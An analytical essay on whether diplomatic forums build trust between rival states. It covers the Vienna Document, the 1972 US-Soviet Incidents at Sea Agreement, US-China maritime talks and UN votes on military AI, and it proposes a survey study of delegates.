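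These measures weakened gradually. Russia held many large exercises without notice to the troops involved, which exempted it from announcing them in advance. For its 2017 Zapad exercise, it announced 12,700 troops, just below the level at which the updated rules would have required it to invite observers, while Western officials expected several times as many. Announcing a number just under the limit does not reassure other states. When Russian forces took over Crimea in 2014, armed men turned back unarmed inspectors from other Vienna Document states at the edge of the peninsula. Russia also restricted Open Skies flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia. The United States left that treaty in November 2020, citing Russian violations, and Russia left in December 2021.

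The lighter measures held up better. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which oversees the Vienna Document, adopted 16 voluntary cyber measures between 2013 and 2016, the last five after the seizure of Crimea. Its members' cyber contacts still held their annual meeting in June 2026. Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, cites research finding that unfriendly states will exchange cyber doctrines but are unlikely to let each other observe cyber exercises. Measures that reveal the least are therefore the most likely to survive a loss of trust. Two OSCE bodies also held formal discussions of military AI from 2019 to 2021, but Miotto reports that they have not held any recently.

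### Ukraine's request in February 2022

Under the Vienna Document, a state alarmed by a neighbour's troop movements can demand an explanation, due within 48 hours, and then call a meeting. Ukraine demanded an explanation on 11 February 2022, with well over 100,000 Russian troops near its borders. Russia did not answer in time, stayed away from the meeting that Ukraine called, and invaded on 24 February.

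The procedure could not have stopped a government that had decided to attack, but it might have given warning. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thought there was a 50 percent chance that the build-up was only an exercise. If a state running an exercise would explain itself 90 percent of the time, and a state planning an attack would send a false explanation 60 percent of the time, then an observer who received no explanation should have lowered the chance of an exercise to 20 percent.

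Russia's silence meant less than that, because Russia had also skipped the meeting when Ukraine used the same procedure in April 2021. Russian troops were building up then too, but they did not cross the border. If Russia would stay silent in 80 percent of exercises and 90 percent of attacks, its silence in 2022 would lower the chance of an exercise only from 50 to 47 percent. Because Russia had already ignored the procedure in a smaller crisis, its silence in 2022 was nearly useless as a warning.

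OSCE diplomats still meet in Vienna, and most members still exchange data and accept visits. These exchanges and visits have therefore survived mainly among states that have little to fear from each other. Miotto thinks states are unlikely to update the Vienna Document soon because the war has destroyed so much trust.

### Rules for warships

Throughout the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed and harassed each other. In May 1967, Soviet destroyers scraped the side of the American destroyer Walker two days in a row in the Sea of Japan. A year later, a Soviet bomber flew low past the carrier Essex in the Norwegian Sea and crashed, killing its crew. Neither government wanted a captain's bad judgement to start a war.

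The US navy secretary, John Warner, and the commander of the Soviet navy, Sergei Gorshkov, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972. It required captains to stay well clear of each other and follow the international rules against collisions. It barred them from aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships, or shining searchlights at a ship's bridge. The navies also agreed on signals to show what a ship was about to do. The Soviets had wanted fixed minimum distances, but the Americans refused, and the agreement left the distance to the captains' judgement.

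Naval attachés passed on complaints, and delegations from the two navies met every year to review the incidents. An officer who had photographs of a dangerous manoeuvre could show them to someone who understood ship handling and could speak to the captain's superiors. Neither navy said much about these meetings in public, so an admiral could accept a complaint without embarrassing his government.

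The first serious test came in October 1973, when the American and Soviet fleets crowded into the eastern Mediterranean during the Arab-Israeli war. Soviet ships practised attacks on American carriers, but neither fleet fired on the other. The reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, killing 269 people. The navies postponed the 1985 review after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany, but held it later.

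The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement a quiet success in 1985, and most historians have agreed that serious incidents became rarer. Better relations in the early 1970s and a more experienced Soviet navy may explain some of the improvement. The agreement did not settle disputes over where ships had a right to be. In February 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union considered closed to them. The agreement also did not make the navies trust each other's governments. Each navy kept preparing to sink the other's fleet, but became better at predicting what its captains would do on an ordinary day.

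### The US-China maritime talks

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 set up talks but gave ships and aircraft no rules to follow. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. The two sides later met under the agreement but disagreed about what had gone wrong. The Americans wanted to discuss how pilots should fly near each other, while the Chinese wanted the surveillance flights to stop.

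| | US-Soviet agreement of 1972 | US-China talks since 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agreement | Rules for ships and aircraft | A commitment to hold talks |
| Main participants | Naval officers | Officers and defence ministry officials |
| Handling of incidents | Mostly private | Often public accusations and videos |
| Where the forces met | Mostly far from both countries | Mostly near China |
| Meetings after a crisis | Continued, with a delay in 1985 | Chinese officers absent in 2020; cancelled in 2022, resumed in 2024 |

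The usual explanation for the difference is the lack of rules. The two governments later agreed on rules for encounters between ships in 2014 and between aircraft in 2015. Yet the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. American officials reported fewer after Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in November 2023. If that is right, Chinese pilots had been able to fly safely all along, and the drop came from a change in their orders.

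A difference in interests explains this better. American and Soviet ships shadowed each other around the world, so each navy needed the other to operate safely. China's forces spent most of the period close to home, where the United States did most of the watching. A risky intercept could pressure Washington to send fewer flights, and a rule that made those flights safer would also have made them easier to continue. Beijing therefore had less reason than Moscow to want the rules to work. This may change as the Chinese navy sails further from home and more foreign ships follow it.

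Washington and Beijing have also used the talks to send political signals. Beijing could cancel them over Taiwan in 2022 because it lost little of practical value by doing so. It would have had more to lose if its navy had relied on the meetings to keep its crews safe.

### Why some channels last

The 1972 agreement lasted because each navy gained from it even while expecting the worst of the other government. It also gave them frequent chances to check each other's conduct. Suppose a navy trying to follow the rules keeps a safe distance in 95 percent of encounters, and one willing to harass others does so in 80 percent. One safe encounter is very weak evidence of which kind of navy it is, but after 20 independent safe encounters, an observer who began at 50 percent should be 97 percent sure that the other navy is trying to follow the rules. Real encounters may not be independent, because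 they may all reflect a single order that admirals can reverse, as the rise and fall in Chinese intercepts suggests. Ukraine, by comparison, had to judge Russia by its response to a procedure that states use only in rare emergencies.

The choice of participants affects how directly a complaint reaches someone in government who can act on it. In the US-Soviet reviews, the people who heard a complaint belonged to the service that could correct the behaviour. A diplomat who receives a message through the UN cyber directory may not know what their country's hackers are doing and may have no influence over them.

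Privacy helps officials admit mistakes, but the UN cyber talks show that a forum can survive public accusations. Those talks lasted because every group had a reason to attend. Small states wanted training and a voice, Russia wanted a new treaty, and the United States and Europe wanted to prevent one. A forum can continue this way for decades without its members becoming any more restrained.

### From ships to software

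When two ships pass too close, both captains see it happen and can photograph the other ship. A state that carries out a cyber intrusion usually wants it to succeed and means it to stay hidden. Accidents with military AI fall between these cases because neither side wants them, as with collisions, but an outsider may be unable to tell an accident from an attack. Another ship can measure its distance from an uncrewed boat as easily as from any other boat, but it can't observe the boat's targeting software.

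The rule against aiming guns at passing ships has not needed rewriting as guns changed, but a rule about how an AI system should behave might need revision every year. Annual meetings would then have to negotiate as well as review. Navies also own their ships and can discipline their captains, while much of the knowledge about AI belongs to companies.

The danger to their crews was a large part of what the American and Soviet navies had in common, and uncrewed machines can remove that danger. In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American drone over the Black Sea, and the drone's operators had to bring it down in the water. Nobody died, and both governments treated the collision as a serious incident but not a crisis. A government may take more risks with an opponent's machines than with its sailors, and so may see less need for rules that protect the machines.

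These forums are also an unusual sample, because talks that collapse after two meetings leave few records and attract less interest from historians. Historians can study how the 1972 agreement held up over decades because it lasted that long. A new forum on military AI is therefore probably less likely to last than this history suggests.

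## What votes and statistics can show about trust

Cross-national statistics can include the forums that failed as well as those that lasted, because they cover hundreds of organisations and thousands of pairs of states. But nobody records trust, so researchers have to infer it from governments' public actions, which governments also take for many other reasons.

### Positions from UN votes

Most studies start from votes in the UN General Assembly, because nearly every state casts dozens of them a year. The oldest method counts how often two states vote the same way. This count also depends on the agenda. If the Assembly adds ten resolutions on a subject that divides two states, their positions will seem to have diverged even if neither has changed.

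Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten addressed this in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (2017), which covers 1946 to 2012. They give each state an "ideal point" for each year, a position on a line that runs roughly from opposing to supporting the international order led by the United States. In simplified form, a state's support for a resolution is

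support = βθ + ε

where θ is the state's position, β is how strongly the resolution divides states along the line, and ε is everything else that affected the vote. The state votes yes if its support is above an upper threshold, no if it is below a lower one, and abstains in between. Suppose that β is 1, the thresholds are 0 and −1, and ε follows a standard bell curve. A state at θ = 1 then votes yes 84 percent of the time. A state at −1 votes yes 16 percent of the time and no 50 percent.

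Bailey and his co-authors compare one year with the next using resolutions that come back with the same content. If a state votes differently on an unchanged text, its position has probably changed. The military AI resolutions can't be used this way because they keep the same title while their requests change each year. The votes alone therefore can't show whether the United States changed its position in 2025 or disliked the new text.

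An ideal point also measures what a government wants, not whether it trusts other governments. The United States and Russia voted on opposite sides of the military AI resolution in 2024 and on the same side in 2025. Using agreement on that resolution to measure trust would wrongly suggest that the two countries came to trust each other much more between those votes.

Money affects votes too. Axel Dreher, Peter Nunnenkamp and Rainer Thiele studied 143 countries from 1973 to 2002 and found that American aid, especially grants and budget support, bought votes in the UN General Assembly. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, report that the UN's shortage of cash made delegations look closely at what each disarmament resolution would cost. A state might therefore oppose a new meeting mainly because of its cost.

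Texts that pass without a vote leave no voting record to analyse. In 2024 the Assembly's disarmament committee adopted a resolution on confidence-building measures in outer space without a vote, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024*. A year later the United States asked for a vote on the same subject, and three states voted no. If any state had already disliked the 2024 text, the voting data would not have shown it.

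### Speeches, experts and conduct

Speeches contain more detail than votes. Alexander Baturo, Niheer Dasandi and Slava Mikhaylov collected more than 7,300 statements that governments made in the Assembly's annual general debate between 1970 and 2014. Software can measure how much of a speech concerns a given subject, or which group of states uses similar vocabulary. But governments are mostly not bound by what they say in speeches. Word counts can also mislead, as delegates may mention trust more often when they are complaining that there is none. The source texts can contain errors too. An automatic United Nations transcript of a committee meeting in November 2025 has the South Korean delegate introducing "drift resolutions" instead of draft resolutions.

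Researchers can instead ask specialists to rate how much two governments trust each other. Specialists can consider context that a program would miss, such as a minister's tone or a cancelled dinner. But they read the same news, so twenty similar ratings may reflect only a few independent opinions. After a friendly summit, they might all raise their scores without knowing whether any official had changed their mind.

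Conduct is usually better evidence than votes because it requires some sacrifice. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*, 149 states voted in committee for transparency in armaments, none voted against, and 25 abstained. The UN has kept a voluntary register of arms transfers since the early 1990s, but in recent years far fewer than half of its members have reported to it. A researcher who looked only at the votes would greatly overestimate how open governments are.

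Conduct also needs interpretation. An unused hotline may mean that relations are calm or that neither side expects an honest answer. Heavy use may mean growing confidence or more incidents at sea. A ministry may publish its weapons-review rules because its parliament demanded them, not to reassure a rival. Records of conduct are more useful when researchers know how many occasions there were to act. Ten hotline calls would suggest that officials relied on the line if there had been twelve incidents, but not if there had been two hundred.

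### What studies of membership found

In *Intergovernmental Organizations, Socialization, and Member-State Interest Convergence* (2007), David Bearce and Stacy Bondanella tested whether belonging to the same organisations makes states want similar things. They compared pairs of states over the decades after the Second World War, using similarity in UN votes to measure how similar their interests were. The interests of pairs that shared more memberships in well-structured organisations converged, but only over the longer term. This is encouraging for patient supporters of forums, but it suggests that it is too early to expect much from a summit series that began in 2023.

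However, states' votes can converge without any change in what officials believe, because members of a bloc such as the European Union coordinate their votes at the United Nations on instructions from their capitals. The practical size of the effect is also hard to judge. The similarity index runs from −1 to 1, and no one knows how large a rise would lead a government to hold back a weapon.

In *Do Intergovernmental Organizations Promote Peace?* (2004), Charles Boehmer, Erik Gartzke and Timothy Nordstrom looked directly at militarised disputes, meaning threats, displays or uses of force between states. They sorted organisations by how developed their institutions were. Minimal organisations hold meetings and gather information, structured ones have bodies and staff to carry out policy, and interventionist ones can also mediate, arbitrate or penalise members. Simply sharing many memberships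 did little for peace. Organisations seemed to reduce disputes when they had a security mandate, strong institutions and members whose interests were already fairly close.

By this classification, every forum on military AI is minimal, if it counts as an organisation at all. The UN groups have a mandate and a secretariat, but none can investigate a member's conduct or impose a penalty. The REAIM summits have even less formal structure. The condition about members' interests is a bigger problem for the claim that forums build trust, because it implies that institutions work best among states that least need reassurance.

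Two studies of economic organisations are more favourable to repeated meetings. Yoram Haftel's *Designing for Peace* (2007) finds that members of regional trade organisations in the 1980s and 1990s had fewer disputes where senior officials met regularly and where cooperation covered more kinds of economic activity. Bearce and Sawa Omori (2005) compared several explanations for why commercial institutions might promote peace and found the most support for regular contact between high-level leaders. They interpret this as trust-building, although they measured meetings and disputes and did not directly measure what the leaders believed. Unlike delegates discussing targeting software, these leaders also had trade to protect.

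The practical size of such effects is easy to exaggerate because militarised disputes are rare. In a typical year, fewer than one pair of states in a hundred has one. A forum that halved the risk for an average pair would lower it by less than half a percentage point, and researchers would need thousands of observations to detect the difference.

Newer work on face-to-face diplomacy has stronger designs but measures something further from trust between governments. Benjamin Goldsmith, Yusaku Horiuchi and Kelly Matush (2021) studied foreign visits by 15 leaders from nine countries over 11 years. They compared 32,456 people in the host countries who were interviewed by pollsters just before or just after a visit began. Approval of the visiting leader rose, and the gain did not vanish immediately. The visit probably caused the change, because the timing of an interview is close to accidental.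 But the people interviewed were members of the public who had mostly seen the visit on the news, and defence officials may be harder to win over.

### Who joins, and who stays

Because states choose which forums to join, a forum that has no effect can look effective. In a hypothetical group of 100 pairs of states, half are friendly and half are wary. 80 percent of the friendly pairs join a forum, but only 20 percent of the wary pairs do. Each year, 2 percent of friendly pairs and 10 percent of wary pairs have a dispute, whether or not they join.

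The forum then contains 40 friendly pairs and 10 wary ones, with an average dispute rate of 3.6 percent. Outside it the rate is 8.4 percent. Members appear less than half as likely to have disputes, but the difference reflects trust that existed before they joined. Departures make the distortion worse, since a state that loses trust in the others may leave, and its disputes then no longer count in the members' average.

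Selection can also make talks look harmful. Washington and Moscow created their naval talks in 1972 because their ships kept nearly colliding. Even with the talks, they would have had more incidents than two countries whose fleets never met, and a careless researcher could conclude that the talks caused the incidents.

A dispute over a monetary rule shows how much the correction can matter. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that states which had accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain foreign payments were more likely to follow it. Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that the Fund encouraged governments to accept the rule once they were ready to comply. After she allowed for this, the commitment itself seemed to have little effect. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then matched states that had accepted the rule with similar states that had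 not, and still found an effect. These experienced researchers disagreed even though the rule was precise and the behaviour visible, so a vague declaration on responsible AI would be much harder to assess.

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for the fact that states with little interest in nuclear weapons were the most likely to join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They still found that members were less likely to pursue these weapons, which is good evidence that selection does not explain everything. But the treaty is binding and comes with inspections, so it may restrain states without increasing trust between them.

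Comparing the same two states before and after they join a forum rules out fixed differences, such as geography, as the cause of any change. But governments often agree to start talks when relations are already improving, as Washington and Beijing did in 2026, and the improvement might have continued without the talks.

### The votes on military AI

States now vote on AI at the UN every year, but changes in the totals may not reflect changes in trust. The General Assembly votes on each resolution twice, first in its disarmament committee and then in full session, and only votes from the same stage are comparable. The totals here are from the committee.

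| Resolution | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI | 165 yes, 2 no, 6 abstaining | 163 yes, 5 no, 5 abstaining | 171 yes |
| Autonomous weapons | 161 yes, 3 no, 13 abstaining | 156 yes, 5 no, 8 abstaining | 163 yes |

The figures for the first two years come from Reaching Critical Will. For 2026, South Korea's government publicised the number of states that voted in favour of the resolution on military AI, and Stop Killer Robots did the same for the one on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* reports an earlier committee vote, in 2023, when a resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 164 to 5 with 8 abstentions. Support for that series of resolutions has therefore fallen twice and then recovered to about its original level.

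Changes in attendance could explain most of this movement. In 2025, yes votes on autonomous weapons rose from 156 in committee to 164 in the full Assembly a few weeks later, and the number of states voting also rose by eight. Yes votes on military AI rose by eight between the 2025 and 2026 committee votes. Twenty UN members did not take part in the 2025 committee vote, so eight of them could account for the whole increase even if no opponent changed its vote. Some published totals may also differ because delegations can report afterwards how they meant to vote. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) includes these "voting intentions".

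Comparing votes taken at the same stage in different years can still give conflicting results. Between 2024 and 2025, support for the military AI resolution fell by two votes in committee but rose by eight in the full Assembly, from 159 to 167.

The vote totals would be a poor measure of trust between rivals even if they were exact. The United States, China and Russia have only three of the Assembly's 193 votes. If all three lost faith in each other's restraint while a few small states that used to be absent began voting yes, the total could still rise. The American switch between 2024 and 2025 was the most important change in the series for anyone worried about an arms race, but it changed the number of yes votes by only one.

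Governments can also vote yes out of fear. A government that watches the major powers rush AI into their armed forces may vote for UN talks because it no longer expects them to hold back on their own. In that case, falling trust would increase the number of yes votes. Other states may vote yes because their trust has grown, and a vote count cannot distinguish between the two reasons.

Resolutions also win smaller majorities when they affect something powerful states own. For example, only 115 states voted in committee for the 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command.

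The sponsor's identity may reveal more about trust. The draft on non-military AI that divided another committee in November 2026 came from Russia, with Belarus, North Korea, Burkina Faso and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports that it called for respect for human rights throughout the life of AI systems, language that Western governments often support. Yet 57 states voted against it. Some opponents surely disliked other parts of the text, but if a state rejects wording it would otherwise accept partly because of who wrote it, its vote is clearer evidence of distrust than a vote in favour would be of trust. Researchers could test for this by comparing votes on near-identical paragraphs from different sponsors.

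More debate in the UN disarmament committee has not brought more agreement. According to the United Nations (2025), delegates made 471 statements in that year's thematic debates, up from 435 the year before. They also requested 160 votes on resolutions or parts of them, which the committee's rapporteur took as a sign of "the continuing divide".

### A study that could answer the question

A better study would question the delegates themselves more than once. It could be done at the General Assembly's new dialogue on military AI or at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which continue to 2028. A university in a country that most delegates regard as neutral could survey them confidentially before their first session, just after it, and again six and eighteen months later. It would put the same questions to officials of similar rank and experience who did not attend.

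The survey should measure trust, predictability and knowledge separately. To measure trust, it could ask officials to estimate the chance that a named state would hold back a particular AI weapon if its rivals did. To measure predictability, it could ask them to forecast something that will soon be public, such as whether that state will publish a new weapons-review policy within a year. To measure knowledge, it should ask questions with known answers, such as whether the Pentagon's 2023 directive allows officials to waive a review. The survey should also ask separately about the foreign delegates and their government, since people often come to like the delegates without changing their view of the government.

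Researchers can use officials who stayed at home to estimate how much the delegates' views would have changed without the meetings. Suppose delegates raise their estimate of the chance that a rival will show restraint from 40 to 50 percent, while their colleagues at home go from 42 to 47. News that reached both groups probably accounts for about five points of the delegates' increase, and the meetings for the other five. If the colleagues' estimate also reaches 50 percent six months later, the delegates may have persuaded them, but researchers would have to ask whether the two groups had talked.

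Ministries choose their delegates, so officials who attend might differ from the start from those who don't. Random selection could solve this in a few cases. If a sponsor can fund 30 officials to attend a regional workshop and 60 qualified people apply, it could draw lots and survey all 60. That would be a real experiment, but it probably wouldn't include officers from the American or Chinese general staff.

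If a delegate moves to another embassy after two years, the researchers should keep surveying the delegate and also survey the successor, who never attended. A successor who starts with the delegate's revised estimate has inherited the change through files or briefings, but if the successor starts with the old estimate, the government has lost what it learned.

Alongside the surveys, two people would separately code each state's public positions: which words it accepts in a draft, what it discloses about its own weapons, and which practices it changes. They should not know which officials attended or what those officials said in the surveys. They should also code the state's positions on a security subject that the forum never discussed. If a new government softens its positions on both subjects at once, the forum is unlikely to be the reason.

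The number of available delegates seriously limits what the study could detect. A simple comparison needs about 175 people in each group for a four in five chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. For an effect of 0.1, which is closer to what the best contact experiments found, it needs nearly 1,600 per group. Surveying people beforehand might halve those figures. Two delegates from each of the 128 parties to the Geneva convention would make 256 people, so the study could detect a moderate effect but would probably miss a small one.

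Officials may also repeat their government's line even when promised confidentiality, and some governments would forbid them to reply. The United States, Russia and China are the most likely to refuse. A study without them could still show whether meetings change delegates' views and whether those changes last after a posting ends, but its results might not apply to these three governments, whose beliefs about one another matter most.
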